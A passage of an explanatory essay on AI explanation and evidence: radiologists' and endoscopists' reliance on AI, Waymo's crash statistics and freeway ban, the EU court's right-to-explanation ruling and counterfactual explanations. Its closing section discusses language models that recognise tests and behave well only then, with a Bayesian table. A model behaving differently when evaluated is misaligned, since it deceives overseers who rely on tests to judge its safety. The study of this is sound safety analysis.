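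The complaint matters much less when a doctor can check the system's suggestion, as a writer can check a spellchecker's correction. It also matters less when a patient is very ill and doctors have run out of ordinary options. MASAI is close to the spellchecker case. If a radiologist recalls a woman because the network marked her mammogram, doctors examine her again and test a tissue sample before they diagnose cancer. They can then explain the diagnosis from her own tissue, regardless of why the network marked the image.

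### When the explanation or the advice is wrong

Hatherley and colleagues doubt that post hoc explanations work as a compromise, though developers often offer them as a way for hospitals to keep an accurate black box. Citing 2021 papers by teams led by Marzyeh Ghassemi and Boris Babic, they warn that an explanation may not accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction, so doctors have to question both. They give the example of a tool that highlights the areas of a breast scan that most influenced a high-risk verdict. The highlighting doesn't tell a doctor who disagrees with the verdict why those areas should count as evidence for it.

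Rudin gives an example of how little a highlighted area can explain. A tool highlights the parts of a photograph that support the label "Siberian husky", then the parts that support "transverse flute", and the two highlighted images look almost the same. People who saw only the first image might have thought they understood how the network recognised the dog.

Sánchez adds that small changes to an image can change its explanation, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. He worries that a persuasive explanation may make doctors trust a system more without helping them notice when it is wrong.

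Highlighting can still be useful if the doctor treats it as a suggestion of where to look. In mammography, a radiologist can inspect the marked area in a few seconds and form an independent judgement. Sánchez thinks this may be why AI has helped doctors find cancers and polyps but has not helped them solve complicated written cases, where checking an answer takes much the same reasoning as working it out. He acknowledges that no study has tested this idea directly.

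Even with images, doctors often fail to catch the system's mistakes. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
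|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because real systems make fewer mistakes and the radiologists knew that no patient would suffer. But even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. In a smaller study, ten British readers found 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% when they used an AI system that failed to flag those cancers. An explanation of the system's marks could hardly have helped, because the system had not marked these cancers.

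None of the studies on which Sánchez mainly relies, including the experiment with 27 radiologists, compared advice with and without explanations. He reasonably worries that persuasive explanations could lead clinicians to accept wrong advice, but these studies don't measure how often that happens. A good test would be to give some clinicians wrong advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation, then count how many in each group rejected it.

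Training may not be enough either. His 2026 review reports that 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI still reasoned less accurately if a language model gave them faulty suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without the training.

### Endoscopists without their AI

Doctors can catch an AI system's mistakes only while they can still do the task themselves. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI helps by highlighting possible growths on the screen. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors working without it.

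In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues examined how well endoscopists who had used such a system performed without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

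The endoscopists may have come to rely on the system to spot adenomas. But the researchers did not assign procedures at random, so the study has the same weakness as the pneumonia data. Perhaps the doctors began to use AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer to find in the others. The researchers still found a drop after adjusting for some differences, but they couldn't rule out every other cause. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts.

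Most trials of AI would miss such an effect because they don't test doctors without AI afterwards. The effect could even have biased MASAI's results, because the same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. If using AI had made them worse at reading without it, they would have detected fewer cancers in the control group, and AI would have looked better than it was. The control group's detection rate shows no sign of a large decline, at 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women and 5.0 overall, but only a comparison with radiologists who had never used the system could rule out a smaller one.

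MASAI's rule that radiologists look at the images before they see the AI's marks may help them keep their skill, because they still have to search for themselves. A hospital could also add regular sessions without AI and compare their results over time. These measures would help keep the doctors good enough to notice when the network fails, and they don't require anyone to understand it.

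## Driverless cars: how much a safety record can prove

Nobody has tested driverless cars in a randomised trial like the Swedish one for breast cancer screening. The main evidence for their safety comes from comparing their crash record with that of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has by far the longest such record. Its robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and passengers and regulators trust them mainly because of that record. California nevertheless barred them from its freeways in November 2026.

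### How Waymo compares its cars with people

On 24 September Waymo (2026) announced its latest analysis, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo gives these rates:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
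| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars therefore had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had more than 1,000. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had 58.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, describe an earlier version of this comparison. To get the human rates, Waymo's researchers do the following:

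1. They take police-reported crashes and total miles driven from state records for the counties where Waymo operates.
2. They keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, leaving out freeways.
3. They give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes.
4. They raise the human injury rate, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.

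Location matters a great deal. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) quotes Waymo's finding that drivers on surface streets in Memphis have 8.4 times the fatal crash rate of drivers in Boston. The fourth step matters less, because without it the human injury rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the data and a peer-reviewed journal published the method. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a complaint that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. The result might then mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. But such braking mainly prevents a car from hitting the one in front, and Waymo's biggest advantage is at intersections, where its cars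 had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. An insurance study that Waymo cites also found about 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for recent human-driven cars.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes its study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study still relied on Waymo's mileage figures, but its results make it unlikely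 that the company's method produced the whole effect.

### Three divided by the number of miles

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a record has to be much longer to show anything about them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how much longer. Suppose a car has the same small chance $p$ of a fatal failure in every mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is

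$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If $p$ is the true failure rate per mile, the probability of driving $n$ miles without a failure falls to 5% when $pn = \ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were above $3/n$, a clean record of $n$ miles would happen less than 5% of the time. A record of $n$ miles without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's failure rate is below $3/n$.

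Kalra and Paddock used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that driverless cars are at least as good as that, a fleet needs

$$n = \frac{3}{1.09 / 100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but not without a death. *Data*, a news report on the company's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was killed by another car. Waymo may not have been at fault, but these comparisons count crashes regardless of fault.

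With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the fleet needs about 435 million miles. If this were the only death in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the best estimate of its death rate would be 0.37 per 100 million miles, a third of the human rate. But the upper bound would be 1.75, well above the human rate. The national figure is also a poor benchmark for particular cities, as the difference between Memphis and Boston shows.

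Measuring a rate to within about 20% takes longer still, because researchers need around 96 events. At Waymo's rate of injury crashes, that takes about 143 million miles, which Waymo passed long ago. At the human rate of deaths, it takes 8.8 billion miles. Quartz (2026) puts Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March, so the company was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, it would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion. If its cars have fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, it will need even longer.

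Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. Its lower rate of serious injuries gives some reason to expect fewer deaths too, since many of the same kinds of crashes cause both. That rate is weaker evidence about a fault that rarely causes a crash but is likely to kill someone when it does.

### New software and new roads

The formula also assumes that $p$ stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software, and its analysis combines miles from many versions. Suppose it released a completely new version every month and nobody could assume that the new one behaved like the old. Human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes in the roughly 17 million miles that Waymo's cars drive in a month, so a version no better than people would soon be noticeable. But a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below 18 per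 100 million miles, a limit more than 16 times the human rate.

Updates can introduce faults. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* describes a recall prompted by cars driving past stopped school buses. The recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 until just before 5 November. The miles driven before August, however many, were no evidence about a fault introduced in a later version.

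In practice, engineers have evidence of a car's safety besides its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post about Kalra and Paddock's argument, a safety researcher points out that nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence in it before it drives. Safe driving then adds to that confidence. An engineer who knows that an update affects only parking can still rely on most of the old evidence about how the car behaves at intersections. This is harder with a neural network, since retraining it to fix one behavior may change others. Understanding the network could help by showing which parts of the old record still apply.

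A new type of road raises the same problem. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison with human drivers because it has driven too few miles on them. Freeway traffic is faster, and only a row of cones may mark a closed lane.

Cars that run the same software can also fail together. If one person misreads a road closure, the next driver may still get it right, but a fault in Waymo's software is in every car that runs it. The formula treats each mile as a separate trial, so it overstates how much the safety record of a fleet of near-identical cars proves.

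### Into the closed lanes

Waymo's driverless cars began using California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, records that cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones six times in April 2026, and that on 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo stopped using freeways, changed the software on 3,871 vehicles and began returning to them on 25 June.

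AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) counts eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

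California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The company kept operating on city streets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One recall concerned closed lanes and the other concerned police officers' hand signals, for which Waymo had already finished the repair.

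Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the closures and that the cars hit nothing. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone doesn't produce a crash report, so Waymo's crash statistics would have looked just as good if its cars had entered a hundred more closures without a collision. *Data* reports that federal crash data contained no incidents involving freeway construction in Phoenix, where Waymo's own filing lists six.

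### What logs and simulation can explain

After the November incidents, regulators needed to know whether the cars had failed to recognise the closures or had recognised them and driven in anyway. They also needed to know why the June repair hadn't worked and how to tell whether the next repair would work.

Waymo's filing on the spring incidents only partly answers the first question. Waymo attributes the incidents to cars that put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. A car with the first fault might swerve into a closed lane to avoid a truck, while a car with the second would not detect that the lane was closed. The form's space for describing the cause is blank.

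Engineers could tell the two faults apart without understanding the network. The cars record what their sensors detect, so an engineer can replay an incident in simulation with the truck removed. If the simulated car stays out of the closed lane, the real car probably entered because of the truck. If the simulated car still enters, the real car probably didn't recognise the closure.

An account of this kind seems to be enough for the hand signals. AutoSpies reports that in May a car stopped when an officer waved it to a stop. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a collision. Engineers can test a repair by hiding simulated officers for different lengths of time, without knowing how the network represents an officer.

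The cases involving freeway closures and school buses are less encouraging. Waymo gave a plausible explanation of the school bus fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), saying that cars had stopped for the buses but set off again too early, and mentioning a feature meant to keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that regulators have opened an inquiry because most of the violations came after the repair. In both cases, Waymo described the fault, changed the software and then saw similar behaviour again. The description may have been wrong or incomplete, or the repair may have been too weak.

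A better understanding of the network might have helped. If engineers had found, for example, that it recognised a closure mainly by an unbroken line of cones, they would have known to test closures with gaps. But current methods may not be good enough for this. The researchers who looked inside KataGo found neurons that responded to rings of stones, but couldn't explain why the program misjudged them.

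Waymo could instead do more testing, and it is much easier to test how its cars handle closures than to measure their death rate. To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without a mistake. It can stage or simulate many of them, and it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The closures would have to vary as much as real ones do, and somebody has to think of the variations. California seems to want this kind of evidence. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

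### The cost of waiting for an explanation

Suppose regulators had refused to allow driverless cars until someone could explain how their networks work, and people had driven all those miles instead. At Waymo's recent pace of about 200 million miles a year, each year of waiting would have meant about 620 more injury crashes, including about 40 with a serious injury or death. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin's analysis of an earlier Waymo record, reported in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025), supports a similar public-health case.

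Nobody can explain in detail how a human driver recognises a cyclist either, and people get a licence after a short test. But examiners can rely on long experience of how people drive after passing it. There is much less experience with neural networks, and they can make mistakes that hardly any person would make.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving car safety, warns in Infobae's report that overall safety figures can work as publicity that plays down unusual cases. The people at risk may also differ from those who benefit, since fewer crashes at city intersections don't protect someone repairing a freeway at night. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Koopman approving of the ban, and Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco, who thinks the cars are still safer than human drivers but often can't understand context.

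California's decision fits both arguments fairly well. It let Waymo continue on city streets, where the record is long and good, and stopped it on freeways, where the record is short and the same mistake kept happening. Regulators based the decision on how the cars behaved, without an explanation of the network. They had to count dangerous behaviour as well as crashes, because the crash statistics would have worsened only after someone was hit.

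People outside the companies can't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. Companies have to report their crashes to the federal government but not how far their cars drive, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

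## A refused phone contract: when a person is owed an explanation

A driverless car's safety record gives passengers a good reason to get in, but a credit agency's record is less useful to someone the agency has marked as a bad risk, because even a very good record doesn't show whether the agency was right about that person. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. She tried to find out why, and her case reached the EU's highest court. On 27 February 2025, the court decided that she had a right to an explanation, regardless of how accurate the agency's scores usually were.

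### An explanation that didn't match the refusal

The Court of Justice of the European Union recounts the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that sells credit scores. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. D&B appealed, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. D&B had told CK only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

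Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the 2019 decision, concluded that D&B had already done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new since losing. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what D&B should disclose. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that D&B had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the formula, and the value D&B had given her for each factor
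- the ranges within which D&B treated different data as the same
- scores that D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

There was good reason to want a check. According to the Vienna court, the information D&B gave CK showed that her credit was very good, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't afford €10 a month. D&B's explanation was easy to follow, but it apparently didn't faithfully explain the score used to refuse her.

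### What the Court required

The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Where it allows them, people can usually contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether it also gave people a right to an explanation, because that word appears only in the regulation's preamble, which isn't binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that there was no such right. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the GDPR's other rights together required explanation in practice, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

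The Court of Justice ruled that the customer was owed an explanation. It reasoned that people can't make full use of their right to contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. It didn't matter that D&B had only supplied a score and the phone operator had refused the contract. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had already held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

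D&B therefore had to explain the procedure and principles it had "actually applied", clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it had used and how, even if the calculation was complex. Handing over an algorithm or a complex formula, or describing every step in detail, would not have been enough, because CK would not have found either concise or intelligible. D&B also had to explain why the real assessment differed from the result it had given her.

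The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, but CK could hardly test faithfulness by reading a short one. The Court's ruling on trade secrets may help. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An authority that has seen the formula can check the explanation against it, even if the customer never sees the formula. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, because a country can't settle the outcome of every case in advance.

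The Vienna court still had to decide CK's own dispute, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade body to draw its attention to the judgment.

### Finding the smallest change

The Court suggested that D&B might tell CK how much a change in her data would have affected the result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, like telling the refused loan applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. That example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Two of the three had argued that the GDPR gave no right to an explanation, but they wanted companies to offer such explanations anyway.

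To find one, they search for an altered set of data that gets the desired score while staying as close as possible to the person's real data:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f_w(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x_i,x') \qquad\quad d(x_i,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_{i,k}-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Here $x_i$ is the person's real data, $x'$ is the altered data, $f_w(x')$ is the score the model gives the altered data, and $y'$ is the score the person needed. $\lambda$ sets the penalty for missing that score. The distance $d$ divides the absolute change in each feature $k$ by $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, which measures how much that feature typically varies between people, and then adds up the results. Without this division, a change of €100 in income would count as a hundred times bigger than a change of one year in age. Adding up absolute changes also favours explanations that alter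 only a few features.

Suppose a phone company accepts anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant who earns €1,800 a month, has lived at her address for one year and has made two late payments scores 52. The median absolute deviations are €500, four years and one late payment. Someone who knows nothing about the program can submit altered copies of her application and note the scores:

| Altered application | Score | Distance |
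|---|---|---|
| No change | 52 | 0 |
| Income of €2,200 | 56 | 0.8 |
| Income of €2,600 | 60 | 1.6 |
| Five years at the address | 60 | 1.0 |
| No late payments | 60 | 2.0 |
| Income of €2,200 and one late payment | 60 | 1.8 |

The closest application that would have succeeded is the one with five years at the address. The company could tell her, "You scored 52. If you had lived at your address for five years, you would have scored 60 and we would have accepted you."

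The example also shows why $\lambda$ has to be large. If it were 0.01, the penalty for leaving the application unchanged would be only $0.01 \times 8^2 = 0.64$, less than the distance of 1 for the best successful change, so the search would return an application that scores below 60. If $\lambda$ is 1, the penalty is 64. In practice, the researchers keep raising $\lambda$ until the altered data scores close enough to the target.

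Filling in this table did not require looking inside the model. The table would be the same whether the scores came from a short sum or from a neural network with millions of parameters, as long as both gave the same answers.

But the explanation depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. When they used a distance that ignored how much each feature varies, the search returned an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4, as a change that would have helped one student. With the formula above, the search kept students' earlier grades the same and changed their exam scores.

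### Many true explanations for one refusal

Four of the altered applications in the table succeed, so the company has four true explanations to choose from. It could mention income and leave out the address. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) borrows the term "explanation hacking" for choosing whichever explanation suits the decision-maker. This matters most when a person wants to challenge a decision, because the company may not want them to find a mistake.

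They also point out that people need different explanations for different purposes. An applicant who wants to do better next time needs to know about something she can change, such as late payments. The "closest" change in the table would take her four years. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know about traits such as race or sex, which she can't easily change and the company shouldn't have used. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had had one more year of experience. The employer would also have hired him if he had been white. They argue that Kenji should be able to challenge the decision because of the role race played, even if the extra year of experience is the smaller change.

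The law school network shows how easily someone could miss such a ground. According to one explanation, the network would have predicted an average grade for a Black student if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 on the exam instead of 28. The explanations for white students mentioned only exam scores, although they came from the same network. An explanation that changes a person's race is evidence that race affected the result, but the absence of such a change isn't evidence that race was irrelevant.

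Checking each suspect feature separately isn't enough either. An employer's model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if we change only her race to white or only her sex to male in the input, but accept her if we change both. Two yes-or-no features give three combinations of changes to check, and ten give 1,023.

A counterfactual can also fail to reveal a mistake in the data. Suppose the two late payments belong to another customer with a similar name. An explanation about the applicant's address would be true but would not help her notice this. She would probably spot the mistake at once if she saw her file. The GDPR gives people a separate right to see their data, as the Court of Justice noted in CK's case. Wachter and colleagues think counterfactuals can guide people to data worth checking, but that works only if the explanation mentions the incorrect entry.

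Advice about the future may be wrong even if the data is correct. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who assumes her explanation will still hold when she is two years older, though it may not. One change can also cause another. If the phone customer moves to a new city for a job that pays €2,600, her time at her address goes back to zero. If each year at an address is worth two points, she will score 58 and the company will refuse her again.

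Huang and Grote suggest letting people try a limited number of altered versions of their own applications. An applicant could then test the feature she is worried about instead of relying on the company to mention it. Go professionals seem to have benefited from a similar freedom once they could use an engine to evaluate moves that nobody had played. Limiting the number of tries would presumably make it harder for a competitor to copy the model.

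### A true explanation of an unfair rule

None of these statements shows that the rule is fair. Time at an address may predict missed payments quite well and still be a bad reason to refuse someone a phone contract, for instance if the rule mainly penalises people who can only get short leases. The applicant can use the counterfactual to show that how long she had lived at her address changed the decision, but she needs other arguments to show that it should not have counted against her.

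Huang and Grote discuss the real case of Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder. His poor results on a personality test counted against him when he applied for low-skilled service jobs. Even if it's true that better results would have got him an interview, he would still have to show that his disorder caused the poor results and that it had little to do with how well he could do the job. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point, but another applicant might get the same explanation and have no such evidence.

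Huang and Grote therefore separate contesting a decision from justifying the use of a model. The person affected has to find grounds for contesting a decision, but the organisation that uses a model has to show that it is reliable and that its use is fair to everyone it is applied to, which ordinary applicants can't be expected to do. Wachter and colleagues agree that large statistical studies are better than individual explanations at revealing systematic bias. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that the legal goal should be justifiable AI rather than explainable AI. That seems right for deciding whether a lender should use a model at all, but CK also needed to know what had happened in her case.

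### Article 86 and its dates

The GDPR provision in CK's case covers only decisions that software makes alone. The EU's AI Act adds a right for some cases in which a person makes the decision with an AI system's help. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include checking creditworthiness and screening job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

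Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes this to mean that anyone with a right to an explanation under the GDPR must rely on the GDPR instead. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC asks for official guidelines on how the two laws interact. It also wants companies to explain decisions without being asked, in enough detail for people to recognise a breach of the law and complain.

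The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. The regulation didn't change Article 86 or give it a new date, so the right to an explanation appears to have applied since August 2026. But the postponed rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk, and without them it isn't clear which systems the right covers.

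Even after December 2027, some people may not be able to use Article 86. If a high-risk system is already on the market by then, the Act will generally apply to the companies that make and use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. None of this affects CK's right under the GDPR.

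American law took a different approach, decades before neural networks were common in lending. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific main reasons or tells applicants they can ask for them. Saying that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons needn't be counterfactuals. For example, "short time at address" might be acceptable, even though it wouldn't tell the applicant that five years would have been enough.

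### Why accuracy may not be enough

A credit agency that is right about 98% of a million people is still wrong about 20,000, and those people need information about their own cases to discover the mistake. This is probably the best argument for a right to reasons, because it also shows that the reasons have to include whatever a person would need to spot a mistake.

Knowing the reasons for a refusal can also help people change their conduct. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, whom Huang and Grote cite, think that being able to reverse an unfavourable decision is a basic good because people plan their lives around rules. This argument applies even if the refusal was correct. But disclosing the reasons can make the score less accurate if people can change the data without changing what it is meant to predict. For example, an applicant who moves but keeps their old address on record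 may score better without becoming a better risk, unlike one who stops paying late. Wachter and colleagues list such gaming among the reasons companies resist disclosure.

The remaining argument is about respect. If Kenji would have got the job had he been white, the employer failed to treat him as an equal, even if the model predicts job performance well on average. Someone who is given no reasons for a refusal also has no chance to answer it. This argument is harder to turn into a rule, since companies often refuse people small things without insulting them. It is strongest when the refusal denies someone something important, or when the reason may be one that nobody should use.

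### Whether people meet the same standard

John Zerilli connects explanation with the ability to appeal, but in 2019 he and several colleagues also argued that people may be applying a double standard to algorithms, because human decision-makers are opaque too. A bank manager can't describe what happened in her brain when she refused a loan, and she may have thought of her stated reasons afterwards. If customers accept "your income is too low" from her, it seems unfair to demand the inner workings of an algorithm. Huang and Grote describe more recent critics who say that a right to explanation would require more transparency than service industries, public policy or even good science normally provide.

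This is a strong objection to demanding a full account of a neural network, but a much weaker one to what CK won, because the Court didn't ask for the algorithm. A counterfactual about her data would be the same sort of reason a manager gives, and easier to test. If you show a manager the same application twice with only the applicant's race changed, you can't be sure the manager hasn't noticed, but a program can process a thousand altered copies in a moment. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence from a program than from a manager if the evidence is so easy to produce.

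We can also remove a double standard by asking more of people. The American notice rule applies whether an employee or a program refuses the loan. BEUC cites an EU case about a police decision, where the Court of Justice held that people need enough information to judge whether going to court is worthwhile. But if an employee of the phone company had read CK's file and refused her without using a score, the GDPR provision she relied on would not have applied. Zerilli and his colleagues have a point about a double standard here, because she would have had just as much reason to want an explanation.

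There is still a case for expecting more from a widely used score than from one manager. A customer can argue with a manager and, if she doesn't change her mind, try another bank. But if many companies buy their scores from the same agency, its mistake about a customer can count against that customer at every one of them. The same would be true if they all used one paper questionnaire and added up the points by hand.

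## Language models that recognise tests: when good behaviour is weak evidence

An auditor can learn how a credit-scoring program treats customers by sending it a thousand altered applications, because the program can't distinguish them from real ones. A language model, however, may recognise that someone is probably testing it, which is called *evaluation awareness*. For example, if testers give it a made-up office job and leave a secret password in the first email, the scene may look as staged to the model as it would to a person.

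KataGo's win rate was misleading because an average can hide a very bad worst case. But KataGo played the same way whether or not anyone was studying it, so researchers could find the flaw by testing it harder. A language model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, however, could pass any number of recognisable tests and still misbehave in use.

Recognising a test does not by itself make a model's results weak evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A perfectly invariant model could recognise every test, and its results would still be a good guide to its behaviour in use. Testers therefore need to know both how often a model recognises tests and how much this changes its behaviour.

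### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test result on the odds that a model is bad, meaning that it would do something seriously harmful in real use:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}$$

The test affects the odds only through the last fraction. If a bad model passes much less often than a good one, the fraction is small and a pass is reassuring. If both pass equally often, the fraction is 1 and a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

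Suppose testers start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is bad, which makes the odds 1 to 9. A good model passes 99% of the time. A bad model passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, but behaves like a good one if it does. The result then depends on how often a bad model recognises tests:

| Tests a bad model recognises | Chance it passes | Chance the model is bad after a pass | After a fail |
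|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.2% | 90% |
| Half | 59.5% | 6.3% | 82% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 9.3% | 50% |
| All | 99% | 10% | 10% |

In the third row, a pass lowers the testers' estimate only from 10% to 9.3%. Ten passes would lower it to 4.6% if the model had an independent chance of missing the signs in each test. But a model that recognises one test in a series will probably recognise others like it, so the true figure would be closer to 9%.

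Testers can still learn a lot from bad behaviour after good behaviour has become weak evidence. In the same row, a failure raises the probability from 10% to 50%, because a good model so rarely fails.

### What testers have found

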